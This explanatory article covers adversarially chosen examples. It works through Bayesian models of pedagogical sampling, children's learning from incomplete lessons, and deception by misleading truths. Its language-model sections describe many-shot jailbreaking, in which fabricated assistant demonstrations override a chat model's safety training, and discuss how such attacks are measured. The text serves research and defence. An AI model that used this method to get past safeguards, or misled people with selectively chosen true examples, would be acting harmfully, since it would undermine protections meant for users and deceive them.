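# Adversarially chosen demonstrations: how the selection of examples steers people and language models

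## What it means to steer a learner by choosing its examples

People and machines learn general rules from examples, and often someone else picks the examples. An adversarial teacher picks them so that the learner reaches a conclusion that the teacher wants but the learner, or the learner's designer, does not. Psychologists study this steering in games between two people, and computer scientists study it as a problem about training sets. More recently, security researchers have studied it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

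*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) describes a teacher who wants to convey the idea "even numbers" with three examples and may show either 2, 2, 2 or 2, 18, 202. Both lists contain only even numbers, and someone drawing three numbers at random from a finite set of even numbers, putting each one back, would be equally likely to draw either list. Yet a learner who sees only 2, 2, 2 will probably conclude that "even numbers" means "the number 2". The paper uses this example to explain why a helpful teacher prefers 2, 18, 202, which rules out more rival ideas. A teacher who wanted to mislead the learner could show 2, 2, 2 and still give only true examples.

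### From examples to a conclusion

A learner here is any person or program that holds several hypotheses, or candidate explanations, and shifts its confidence among them as it sees examples. Its confidence in a hypothesis is called the prior before it sees the examples and the posterior afterwards. The likelihood is the probability that these examples would appear if the hypothesis were true.

Bayes' rule connects the three. In words, the posterior of a hypothesis is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of the same product over all the hypotheses under consideration. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, write it for a hypothesis $h$ and data $d$ as

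$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Suppose the learner considers just three hypotheses, "only the number 2", "even numbers up to 202" and "whole numbers up to 202", gives each a prior of one third, and assumes the examples are drawn at random from the true concept. The likelihood of 2, 2, 2 is 1 under "only the number 2" and about one in a million under "even numbers", because there are 101 even numbers up to 202. The posterior of "only the number 2" is therefore above 0.99999. If the examples are 2, 18, 202 instead, the posterior is zero for "only the number 2", 8/9 for "even numbers" and 1/9 for "whole numbers".

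These results depend on the learner's sampling assumption, which is its belief about how someone picked the examples. A learner might instead believe that the teacher draws numbers blindly from 1 to 202 and then states whether each one fits the concept. Shafto and colleagues call this weak sampling, and they call random drawing from the concept itself strong sampling. For a learner who assumes weak sampling, 2, 2, 2 is equally unlikely under all three hypotheses, so the posteriors stay at one third each. An adversarial teacher benefits when the learner's sampling assumption differs from how the teacher really picks examples. Such a mismatch can easily arise in machine learning, where designers commonly assume that the training data are independent random draws, as Ouyang and Frank (2017) point out in *Pedagogical learning*.

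### Language models as learners

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Training adjusts its weights, the stored numbers that determine its output. In-context learning is the model's ability to pick up a task or behaviour from examples in its prompt, the text it receives before it responds, without any change to its weights. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, describe a prompt that lists English words with their French translations, after which the model translates the next English word into French. Each worked example is called a demonstration, or shot. Researchers first demonstrated in-context learning in OpenAI's GPT-3, and it also improves summarising, arithmetic and reasoning. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats it as Bayesian inference over concepts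 that the model acquired in training. On this view, "prior" and "posterior" apply to models as well as to people, at least as a description of their behaviour.

The context window limits how many demonstrations a prompt can hold. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* defines it as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself. Developers measure its size in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), the largest windows grew during 2023 from about 4,000 tokens (a long essay) to 10 million (several novels). Ackerman and Panickssery worked with a window of 8,192 tokens, which could reliably hold 49 question-and-answer pairs from one of their datasets. Claude Fable 5 has a window of a million tokens, enough for roughly 6,000 pairs of the same length. This growth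 made many-shot jailbreaking practical. In this attack, someone fills a long prompt with demonstrations of forbidden behaviour so that the model continues the pattern.

A chat model receives its prompt as a list of messages, each with a role that marks its source. System messages carry standing instructions from whoever runs the service, user messages carry what the person types, and assistant messages carry the model's replies. Ackerman and Panickssery explain that models learn during training to read these roles differently. System text is authoritative, assistant text normally shows the model behaving as it should, and user text may contain anything. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company intends its models to behave, adds a developer role for the makers of applications and ranks system instructions first, then developer instructions, then user instructions. It gives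 no authority to assistant messages, tool output or quoted text. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, and the summary in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions no change to this ranking.

The application sets each message's role, so the "assistant" label doesn't guarantee that the model wrote the message. OpenAI, for example, allows developers to send assistant messages that the model never generated. But Anil and colleagues noted in 2024 that the consumer products ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert an invented history, so the basic form of their attack required access to the developer API.

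Safety training, a later part of a chat model's training, uses sample conversations and rewards for good responses to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. When a prompt then shows an assistant complying with one harmful request after another, those examples push the model towards compliance, against its safety training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells the assistant not to let lower-level content, "including its own previous messages", influence how it interprets higher-level principles, but OpenAI adds that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. Newer models remain susceptible. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports that on all seven models it covers, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5, attacks succeeded more often as the number of harmful demonstrations rose.

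### Two measures of success

The attack success rate is the share of forbidden requests that a model answers under a given attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a common version, which in slightly simplified form is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for some } t \le K\,\big]$$

Here $q_i$ is one of $n$ requests, $y_{it}$ is the model's response to it on attempt $t$, and $K$ is the number of attempts. The judge $J$ is a person or program that returns 1 for a success. A request counts as one success if at least one attempt on it succeeds.

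The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 requests. Translating the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic scored 96.0% when the judge only checked that a response contained no stock refusal phrase, but 2.7% when another language model judged whether the response was specific and convincing. Many of the apparent successes were false. In 31 of the 50 final responses they reviewed from Vicuna, one of the three models, it had only translated the request back into English.

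One of the eight attacks put twenty harmful demonstrations in front of the request. The results on Vicuna show why a success rate needs a baseline beside it:

| Judge | Request alone | With twenty demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | 30% | 40% |
| Trained classifier | 4% | 4% |
| Language model | 24% | 44% |

The demonstrations added ten, zero, or twenty points. Ten points is five of the 50 requests, and Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that their differences are statistically significant. The same attack never scored above 2% on the other two models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test from an industry consortium, pairs every attack measurement with the rate of unsafe responses to the unmodified prompts.

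An attack's success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker makes. An attack that works 1% of the time on a single try has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 independent tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparing two success rates is meaningful only if both are valid measurements of comparable quantities. They liken the usual mistake to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. They also observe that most jailbreaking studies equate safety with refusal, an assumption that other researchers increasingly question.

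The negative log-likelihood avoids the judge altogether. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular answer, so a lower value means a likelier answer. Anil and colleagues average it over many cases:

$$\text{NLL} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(a^* \mid q_1, a_1, \dots, q_n, a_n, q^*)\big]$$

The pairs $q_1, a_1$ to $q_n, a_n$ are the demonstrations, $q^*$ is the final request, and $a^*$ is a harmful answer to it that the experimenters wrote beforehand. The measure can detect changes while harmful answers are still rare. If the probability of a harmful answer rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the negative log-likelihood falls from 9.2 to 4.6 (using natural logarithms). A test that samples one response to each of 50 requests would more likely than not find no harmful answers either time.

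A model may give the prepared answer a low probability and still comply in different words, so a low probability does not establish that the model would refuse. The measure also requires access to the model's probabilities. Anil and colleagues lacked that access for Google DeepMind's models and had to leave them out of their comparison.

### Three attacks that resemble hostile demonstrations

Attack success rate originated in work on perturbed inputs, or evasion attacks. Hostile demonstrations are easy to confuse with evasion, poisoning and prompt injection. According to the OECD's summary, a 2025 taxonomy by NIST, the US standards agency, lists evasion and poisoning among attacks on predictive systems, and direct and indirect prompt injection among attacks on generative ones.

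Evasion means perturbing an input to fool a classifier, for example by changing a few pixels of a photograph so that the program mislabels what it shows. The classifier applies the same rule as before to an altered input. Hostile demonstrations, by contrast, can change which behaviour the model infers it should produce without altering the final request.

Prompt injection places a command in text that the model will process; the *Model Spec* gives the example of malicious instructions hidden in a website. As a remedy, OpenAI ranks instructions by source, so a command in a web page has no authority. But a list of demonstrations need not contain any command, so a model could disregard every command in untrusted text and still continue a pattern it found there. A single web page can contain both kinds of attack.

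In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the examples a model trains on. This closely resembles the adversarial choice of demonstrations, more so than other attacks do, because in both cases the attacker picks examples to produce a chosen result. The effects of poisoning are stored in the model's weights and can reach everyone who uses the model, whereas demonstrations in a prompt affect only the responses generated from that prompt. The theory of optimal training sets applies whether the person choosing the examples intends to help or to harm.

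### True examples and invented ones

An adversarial teacher may be able to select examples, fabricate them, or both. Selection means showing some true examples and leaving out others, while fabrication means inventing false ones.

The human studies mostly concern selection. Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues (2017), in *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying*, distinguish lying from being uninformative and from misleading someone with a truth. In one of their scenarios, a man comes home from Las Vegas after winning $2,000 at poker and losing $4,500 at other games. If his wife asks whether he gambled and he mentions only the poker, he tells the truth but leads her to think he won money overall. Their main experiments forbid lying. A pirate must give an explorer a hint about which of four treasure maps is genuine, and may mark only places that really hold treasure.

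Studies of jailbreaking by demonstration use fabricated examples. Anil and colleagues used another language model to write fictitious dialogues in which an assistant answers questions that the real one would normally refuse. Ackerman and Panickssery refer to a "fake" assistant. The examples are false mainly in their attribution. An answer about picking locks may be accurate, but the model under attack never gave it. These experiments also rely less on careful selection than the human ones do. Both teams drew demonstrations at random from a pool, although the range of topics in the pool mattered. Findings about people shown true but slanted examples therefore do not automatically apply to models shown invented ones.

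The two powers also require different checks. A company that keeps its own record of a conversation can tell which assistant messages its model produced and identify any that were invented. A record doesn't help with 2, 2, 2, because every example is true, so the learner has to consider why the teacher picked those numbers and not others.

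## What learners infer when they think a helpful teacher chose the examples

A learner who wonders why someone picked 2, 2, 2 needs some idea of how people pick examples. People usually expect a teacher to know the answer and to choose examples that make it easy to find. Psychologists use the term "pedagogical inference" for learning that relies on this expectation. It lets learners draw strong conclusions from very few examples, but those conclusions are reliable only if whoever chose the examples meets the expectation.

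### Three sampling assumptions

Shafto and colleagues compare weak and strong sampling with a third assumption, pedagogical sampling. Each supplies a different likelihood for Bayes' rule.

Under weak sampling (a blind pick, then a correct label), the likelihood of an example from $n$ available objects is

$$P(d \mid h) = \frac{1}{n}$$

for every concept that agrees with the label, and zero for the others.

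Under strong sampling (a random draw from the concept itself), each of the concept's $|h|$ members has the likelihood

$$P(d \mid h) = \frac{1}{|h|}$$

and everything outside the concept has a likelihood of zero, which is why 2, 2, 2 pointed so strongly to the smallest concept.

Under pedagogical sampling, a teacher who knows the concept picks examples for their effect on the learner's belief:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto \big(P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)\big)^{\alpha}$$

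The sign $\propto$ means "in proportion to". The learner reasons back from that choice, using the teacher's probabilities as the likelihood in Bayes' rule:

$$P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) = \frac{P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Each equation depends on the result of the other. To solve them, Shafto and colleagues start from random sampling, calculate what a learner would believe after each possible example and which examples a teacher would therefore choose, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. The starting point matters because the equations can have more than one solution. They start from weak sampling when the teacher can also show things that don't belong to the concept, and from strong sampling otherwise. Shafto and colleagues claim only that the solution describes the conclusions people reach, not that people do these calculations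 in their heads.

The exponent $\alpha$ sets how strongly the teacher favours the most effective examples. At $\alpha = 0$ the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit the concept, and as $\alpha$ grows the teacher increasingly picks the most effective one. At $\alpha = 1$, which the paper uses for all its results, the teacher is twice as likely to choose one example over another if it would leave the learner twice as confident in the right concept. A moderate value suits a teacher who does not know exactly what the learner believes, because the teacher then chooses among several good examples.

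### One example, worked through

Suppose there are three objects, a, b and c, and three possible concepts, {a}, {a,b} and {a,b,c}. The learner gives each concept a prior of one third and then sees "a".

Under weak sampling "a" is equally likely whichever concept is true, so belief in {a} stays at 0.33. Under strong sampling the likelihoods are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, which add up to 11/6, and belief in {a} rises to 6/11, or 0.55. One round of pedagogical reasoning, with $\alpha = 1$ and strong sampling as the start, goes as follows:

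1. Calculate what a learner who assumes strong sampling would believe after each possible example. After "a", the beliefs in the three concepts are 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. After "b", they are 0, 3/5 and 2/5. After "c", only {a,b,c} is left.
2. Calculate what a teacher would show. A teacher of {a} can show only "a". A teacher of {a,b} weighs 3/11 for "a" against 3/5 for "b", and so shows "a" with probability 0.31. A teacher of {a,b,c} weighs 2/11, 2/5 and 1, and shows "a" with probability 0.11.
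3. Use 1, 0.31 and 0.11 as the new likelihoods of "a". They add up to about 1.43, so belief in {a} is now 0.70.

Further rounds repeat these steps from the new numbers.

| Sampling assumption | Belief in {a} | Belief in {a,b} | Belief in {a,b,c} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Strong | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Pedagogical, one round | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Pedagogical, two rounds | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
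| Pedagogical, three rounds | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The learner's belief in {a} slowly approaches 1. In the limit, the teacher shows a different example for each concept ("a" for {a}, "b" for {a,b} and "c" for {a,b,c}), so a learner who knows this can identify the concept from a single example. A larger $\alpha$ speeds up this process. With $\alpha = 2$, belief in {a} reaches 0.83 after one round.

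A badly chosen example does more damage when the learner reads more into the teacher's choice. Suppose the true concept is {a,b,c} and the teacher shows only "a", through carelessness or on purpose. The example is true, but the learner's belief in the right answer is 0.33 under weak sampling, 0.18 under strong sampling and 0.08 after one round of pedagogical reasoning.

### Do people reason this way?

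Shafto and colleagues tested the equations with three teaching games, in which participants either chose examples to teach a concept or inferred a concept from examples.

In the game about rules, 73 students worked with rectangles on a square board. Teachers saw a rectangle and clicked on two points to help someone else locate it, and the computer marked each point as inside or outside. Under the pedagogical equations, inside points should fall in the corners and outside points just beyond the edge, whereas random clicks would be scattered. Adjusted for area, 87% of the teachers' inside points were in corners, and 97% of their outside points were in the nearest of three bands around the rectangle. Learners who believed that a teacher had picked two inside points drew rectangles with those points near the corners. A comparison group who picked their own points did not tend to do this. However,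 that group also saw different points, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of believing that a teacher chose them.

The game about prototypes isolates the effect of believing that a teacher chose the examples. The concept was a range of line lengths clustered around an average, printed on 27 cards. Of 28 teachers asked to pick three cards, nearly half chose one short, one medium and one long line, whereas random drawing would mostly yield three medium ones. The pedagogical equations fitted their choices far better than strong sampling did. The researchers then showed three cards to each of 84 learners and asked how likely various other lines were to belong. Some learners saw cards that a teacher had picked, and others saw random cards. Within each group, the researchers told some learners that a teacher had chosen the cards and the rest that the cards were random. Learners who believed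 a teacher had chosen the cards generalised less broadly (p < 0.005), whether or not one actually had. Those who saw random cards but believed a teacher had chosen them generalised most narrowly, as the equations predict.

The causal game, with 86 students, used three variables that could switch one another on. One variable might cause both of the others (a common cause), two might each cause the third (a common effect), or the three might form a chain. Teachers had two turns to switch on a variable in front of a learner. Their choices correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.97, although each correlation rests on only six possible pairs of choices. Learners then judged ambiguous evidence, such as someone switching on the same variable twice and all three coming on both times. This fits a common cause and a chain equally well, but a teacher who wanted to convey a chain would have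 used the second turn on the middle variable, so a learner who trusts the teacher should favour the common cause. Learners who believed a teacher had made the choices favoured it more than those who thought the person was just experimenting. The difference was clear among learners who had first played the teacher (p < 0.01) and borderline among those who had not (p = 0.054).

Experience as a teacher also mattered in the rectangle and causal games. Learners who had taught first showed all seven effects that the researchers looked for, while those who had not showed only four. Shafto and colleagues suggest that the full reasoning is demanding, and that people who have just chosen examples can remember what a teacher would do instead of working it out. Teachers fit the equations well, but ordinary learners draw only some of the inferences that the equations allow.

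### Showing and merely doing

People learn much from others by watching them act, but the person they watch may not be trying to teach. Ho and colleagues asked 60 people to move through a small grid to a reward. Half only had to collect the reward, while the other half had to show a partner where it was. On average, people showing a partner took the more revealing route on 1.82 of three trials per goal, compared with 1.05 for people only collecting the reward.

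Shafto, Goodman and Frank (2012), in *Learning from others*, work out how an observer's conclusions should depend on why someone acted. In their example, Bob presses two buttons on a box at once and a light comes on. The light may need button A, button B, or both together. If Bob pressed at random, the three explanations remain equally likely. If Bob knows how the box works and only wants the light on, the observer should favour "both together", because under either of the other explanations he would sometimes have pressed just one button. If he picks evenly among the presses that work, the probability of "both together" is one half. If Bob is teaching, "both together" is the only sensible reading, because a teacher would not press a button that the learner might mistake for a cause.

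An omission can also tell an observer nothing when the person is pursuing their own goals. If Tim pulls a toy's knob because he loves the squeak it makes, the observer can't infer whether the toy does other things. But if Tim pulls the knob to teach someone how the toy works and then stops, the observer should conclude that the toy only squeaks.

### Preschoolers and the squeaking toy

Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, tested this conclusion on 85 children aged four to six in a science museum. They built a plastic-pipe toy with four hidden functions: it squeaked, lit up, played notes and showed the child's face reversed in a mirror. In the taught group, the experimenter announced "I'm going to show you how my toy works" and twice pulled a tube to make it squeak. In the interrupted group, she gave the same lesson, then broke off, saying she had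 forgotten to write something down. In the naive group, she pretended to have just found the toy and to set off the squeak by accident. The baseline group saw none of the functions. She then invited every child to work out how the toy worked, and each child played alone.

| Group | Playing time (seconds) | Kinds of action tried | Share of time on the squeaker | Other functions found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
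| Taught | 119 | 4.00 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted | 180 | 5.30 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Naive | 133 | 5.90 | 38% | 1.20 |
| Baseline | 206 | 6.15 | n/a | 1.15 |

The taught children differed from the other groups on every measure. The comparison with the interrupted group is the most informative, because those children heard the same words and saw the same demonstration but had reason to think the teacher might have gone on to show more. They found nearly twice as many of the remaining functions as the taught children did. The naive group showed that the teacher's knowledge also matters, since children did not treat an ignorant adult's silence as evidence that there was nothing more to find.

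The children in the taught group reasoned well but reached a false conclusion. Nothing the experimenter showed them was false, but she demonstrated only one of the four functions she knew of, which Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge was deceptive.

In a further experiment with 64 children, the researchers tested whether a lesson misleads only the person being taught. Some children were taught directly. Others watched from two metres away while the experimenter taught another child, taught the watching child's own parent, or made the toy squeak for her own pleasure. On average, the directly taught children tried 3.13 kinds of action and found 0.50 of the toy's other functions. Children who overheard a lesson to another child explored similarly little (3.94 and 0.75). Those who overheard a lesson to an adult explored more widely (5.31 and 1.31), as did those who watched the experimenter please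 herself (5.13 and 1.00).

Bonawitz and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that a good teacher fits the examples to what the pupil already believes, so a bystander can rely on the lesson only if the bystander starts from similar beliefs. Children may assume similar beliefs in another child but not in an adult. Alternatively, they may have paid less attention to a lesson given to a parent. The researchers could not rule this out entirely, though the children learned to make the squeak equally well in both cases.

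A later study supports part of this account. Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, gave 148 Hungarian preschoolers a different toy with four functions. Children who saw a taught demonstration tried 4.44 kinds of action, against about six in the three other experimental groups. They also found fewer of the remaining functions (0.72 against 1.03 to 1.34), but that difference was not significant after correction for two comparisons. Playing time did not differ.

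In another group, the child found a function alone, and the adult then said "This is how this toy can be played with!" These children spent as much of their time on that function as the taught children did, yet their exploration was not significantly narrower than that of children who had no instruction. Zsoldos and Király conclude that teaching and exploring can work together. The result is also consistent with reasoning about sampling, since the adult did not choose the function the child found, so it carries little information about what the adult left out. However, when the groups were pooled by type of instruction, children explored somewhat less after any teaching, with or without a demonstration.

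### Noticing that a teacher has left something out

People assume others are being helpful outside lessons too. According to *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, several theories of conversation agree that listeners routinely expect speakers to be informative enough. This expectation would be less dangerous if learners could detect when a teacher breaks it.

Under favourable conditions, older children can recognise when a teacher has left something out. In *Sins of omission* (Gweon, Pelton and colleagues, 2014), six- and seven-year-olds rated a puppet that taught another puppet about a toy. The teacher always demonstrated one function. For some children, that was all the toy did, while for others the toy had three more functions. Children rated the teacher lower in the second case, although the demonstration was identical. The difference between the groups was large, at about 1.1 standard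 deviations. In another experiment, six-year-olds explored a new toy more broadly if the teacher presenting it had previously left something out.

Younger children have more trouble. Gweon and Asaba (2018), in *Order Matters*, repeated the rating task with videos and had each child judge both kinds of teacher. As a group, six- and seven-year-olds told the teachers apart regardless of order. Four- and five-year-olds did so only if they had seen the fully informative teacher first. When four-year-olds were asked to choose between the two after seeing both, they preferred the informative one. Gweon and Asaba suggest that young children struggle to think, unprompted, of what the teacher could have shown instead. Even toddlers treat a teacher's silence as evidence that there is nothing more to find, so children can be misled by an incomplete lesson several years before they can reliably find fault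 with it.

In both studies, the children already knew everything the toy could do when they judged the teacher, unlike the puppet pupil or a real learner. These results show that children can notice an omission when they know the subject independently of the lesson, and that they then remain doubtful in the next lesson. The experiments don't show that a learner can tell from a lesson alone that it is incomplete.

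### A teacher's picture of the learner

The equations also require teacher and learner to share the same list of candidate concepts and the same priors. In practice, teachers have to guess what learners have in mind. Ouyang and Frank had 39 adults teach rules about strings of text, including "exactly five digits". Some people who learned from the teachers' examples decided that the digits had to be in increasing order. A teacher who shows 12345 without having thought of that rule will not think to exclude it.

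The same adults mislabelled 6.6% of their examples on average. Ouyang and Frank still found that a program that assumed a helpful teacher generally learned better from these examples than one that assumed weak sampling. In one setting, it gave the right rule a probability of 0.80, compared with 0.25 for the other program. The test was easy, with only three candidate rules at a time. Ouyang and Frank also conjecture that mistakes are especially damaging to a learner that assumes a helpful teacher, but they did not test this.

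Human teachers may know things about their pupils that the equations leave out. In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 151 people each taught sets of three short bead patterns. For each set, they made one ten-bead necklace that contained all three patterns and served as the only example. The pedagogical equations described their choices better than strong sampling did. But people made simpler necklaces than the equations predicted, and tended to lay the patterns out one after another from left to right, as if for a reader. When 295 other people tried to recover the patterns, they did better with necklaces from the pedagogical model than with random ones, and better still with necklaces made by people.

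Even so, these learners recovered only about one pattern in three. A simulated learner that assumed random sampling did slightly better, averaging 1.17 patterns to their 0.99. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that people benefited from reasoning about the teacher's intentions rather than just from clearer examples. It does suggest that someone who understands how a learner interprets examples can choose more effective ones than the standard equations yield.

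Shafto and colleagues mention that a learner could estimate $\alpha$ from the teacher's record instead of simply assuming the teacher is helpful. The six-year-olds who explored more after an incomplete lesson behaved roughly as if they had lowered their estimate. But a teacher with $\alpha = 0$ picks examples at random, and no higher value describes a teacher who wants the learner to be wrong.

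## How true examples can mislead, and what suspicion costs

A negative $\alpha$ describes such a teacher. Ransom and colleagues use one to explain how a sender, meaning anyone who chooses what a learner sees, can deceive without lying. They imagine someone who has shot a neighbour's hamster and wants to hide it. He could lie by denying it, or be uninformative by talking about the new Justin Bieber album. He could also mislead by saying "I was not at home when your hamster was shot", which is true because he took the hamster to a park before shooting it.

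The philosopher Paul Grice held that listeners expect speakers to be truthful, relevant and as informative as the situation requires. A denial breaks the expectation of truth. A sudden change of subject invites suspicion because it is plainly irrelevant. The remark about not being at home leaves out the important part, but the neighbour can't easily tell. This tactic, called "paltering", is common in negotiations. PsyPost's *Study on paltering* (2016) reports that it can seriously harm the reputation of people who use it.

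In a preliminary study, Ransom and colleagues gave 96 psychology students seven scenarios with a clear motive to deceive, including the one about the gambler back from Las Vegas. For each, the students chose among seven replies: the full truth, two lies, two uninformative remarks and two misleading truths. They chose the full truth 37% of the time, a misleading truth 37%, an uninformative remark 15% and a lie 10%. The scenarios were imaginary, so nobody risked anything by lying, yet misleading truths were nearly four times as common as lies.

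### A model of hostile senders

The model keeps the pedagogical equation for a teacher's choices but allows $\alpha$ to fall below zero. A positive $\alpha$ still describes a helpful sender and zero a random one, while a negative $\alpha$ describes a hostile one. At $\alpha = -1$, if one example would leave the learner half as confident in the truth as another would, the sender is twice as likely to choose it.

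The learner doesn't know which kind of sender chose the example, and so averages over the kinds that seem possible:

$$P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid x) \propto \sum_{s} P_{\text{sender}}(x \mid h, s)\,P(h)\,P(s)$$

Here $x$ is a true example, $h$ is a hypothesis, and each $s$ is a kind of sender, defined by its motive and its assumptions about the learner. $P(s)$ is the probability the learner gives that kind of sender before seeing the example. Psychologists call adjusting one's trust to a source's likely knowledge and motives "epistemic vigilance". In this model, a more vigilant learner gives more weight to hostile senders.

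Ransom and colleagues compare three learners. A trusting learner thinks the sender is either helpful or inattentive ($\alpha = 1$ or $0$). An untrusting learner is certain that the sender is hostile ($\alpha = -1$) and that the sender wrongly believes the learner trusts him. A suspicious learner considers both views possible.

According to the model, a hostile sender should often mislead a trusting learner. When a hint looks informative, the learner concludes that someone helpful chose it with care, and then reads even more into it. If the learner is untrusting, the sender should prefer to be uninformative. The sender also has less reason to mislead as the hint gives away more real information.

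### Pirates and treasure maps

Ransom and colleagues tested these predictions with the treasure-map game. Participants played the pirate, and the explorer was imaginary. On each trial the pirate chose one of three hints. The helpful hint ruled out every map except the real one, and the uninformative hint ruled out none. The misleading hint closely resembled one of the false maps and ruled out none, one or two of the four maps.

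In the first experiment, 120 students made 30 choices each. They chose the misleading hint less often when it ruled out more maps (p < 0.001), and overall they preferred the uninformative hint. To vary the explorer's suspicion, the researchers told the students that the hint came from a random member of a crew of six and that the explorer knew how many were deceivers. That number ranged from one to five but had no significant effect on the choice of hint (p = 0.11).

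The researchers suspected that participants had found the crew too hard to keep in mind, so in the second experiment they told participants whether the explorer thought the hint came from a teammate or an opponent. They recruited 98 adults online and excluded 22 who had not shown that they understood the game, leaving 76. Participants again chose the uninformative hint most often, but they chose the misleading one far more often when the explorer expected a teammate than when the explorer expected an opponent (p < 0.001).

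These p-values overstate the certainty somewhat, because the tests treat every choice as independent although each person made many. The second effect is still large. Judging from the contrast between the experiments, people exploit trust when someone tells them directly that it is there, but they don't readily infer it from the proportion of deceivers in a group.

### The price of trust and the price of suspicion

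In the earlier example, where the concepts {a}, {a,b} and {a,b,c} start out equally likely, an extremely hostile sender, with a very large negative $\alpha$, always shows "a", whichever concept is true. This is because "a" is always the true example that leaves a learner who assumes strong sampling least confident in the right concept.

After one round of pedagogical reasoning, a helpful teacher shows "a" with probability 1, 0.31 or 0.11, depending on the concept. The adversary shows it with probability 1 for all three concepts. A learner who thinks the helpful teacher and the adversary are equally likely averages the two probabilities for each concept and gets 1, 0.66 and 0.56. Dividing each average by their sum gives the middle row of the table.

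| Learner's view of the teacher | Belief in {a} | Belief in {a,b} | Belief in {a,b,c} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly helpful | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Equally likely helpful or hostile | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Certainly hostile | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

If {a,b,c} is true and the teacher is the adversary, suspicion helps. The fully trusting learner assigns the right concept a probability of 0.08, the undecided learner 0.25, and the learner who is certain the teacher is hostile 0.33. That last learner avoids being misled but learns nothing, since 0.33 was the prior.

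If {a} is true and the teacher is helpful, the same suspicion does harm. As suspicion grows, belief in the right concept falls from 0.70 to 0.45 and then to 0.33. The teacher had to show "a", the concept's only member, but the example still makes the undecided learner more suspicious. The learner's estimate of the chance that the teacher is hostile rises from 50% to 68%, because the adversary always shows "a", whereas a helpful teacher shows it less than half the time on average.

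Suppose a learner faced only these two situations. Complete distrust would lower the learner's belief in the truth by 0.37 in the helpful case and raise it by 0.25 in the hostile one, so it would raise the average only if more than 59% of teachers were hostile. The threshold is lower if confident mistakes are penalized especially heavily. It falls to 34% if the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the truth.

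A milder adversary reveals more. At $\alpha = -1$, the value Ransom and colleagues use, the sender shows "a" only 61% of the time when {a,b,c} is true. A learner who expects this adversary and sees "a" gives {a,b,c} a probability of 0.27, but would learn more from seeing "b" or "c".

### How learners come to distrust a source

The table takes the learner's initial suspicion as given, but in practice learners form a view of their sources from experience. Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, model a child who hears someone name an object and must judge the name and the person together:

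$$P(w, k, m \mid \ell) \propto P(\ell \mid w, k, m)\,P(w)\,P(k)\,P(m)$$

In this version of their notation, $w$ is the object's true name and $\ell$ is the name the child hears from an informant who, unlike the pirates, can lie. The term $k$ is whether the informant knows the true name, and $m$ is whether the informant wants to help or to hinder.

A child who already knows what an object is called can judge an informant by the name they give. Someone who guesses among four names gets four objects in a row wrong only about 32% of the time, while a knowledgeable deceiver always gives the wrong name. A long run of errors therefore suggests deceit more than ignorance. A child who doesn't know the object can instead check whether several informants agree, because ignorant or hostile people are unlikely to give the same answer unless they collude.

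Shafto, Eaves and colleagues fitted the model to four earlier studies of young children. In one, *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception* (Mascaro and Sperber, 2009), a puppet looked under two cups and pointed to the one that supposedly hid a sweet. At first, four-year-olds always chose that cup. After an adult warned them that the puppet always told lies, they chose the other cup about 77% of the time. Three-year-olds kept following the puppet despite the warning.

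The model reproduces the four-year-olds' answers if it assumes they start with a moderate expectation of 0.6 that people are helpful. For three-year-olds, the best-fitting value is 0.9, held more firmly, so a single warning barely changes it. But the researchers acknowledge that three-year-olds may not understand the word "liar". Mascaro and Sperber found that even three-year-olds preferred a kind speaker's claims to a mean speaker's, so they have some vigilance before they can recognize a lie.

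In *Parameterizing developmental changes in epistemic trust*, Eaves and Shafto (2016) extended the analysis to 11 studies with participants aged eight months to adulthood. They found that reasoning about intentions develops clearly with age, while reasoning about knowledge hardly changes. They fitted the model separately to each of 24 conditions, which makes a good fit easy to achieve, so the evidence comes from the trend across ages.

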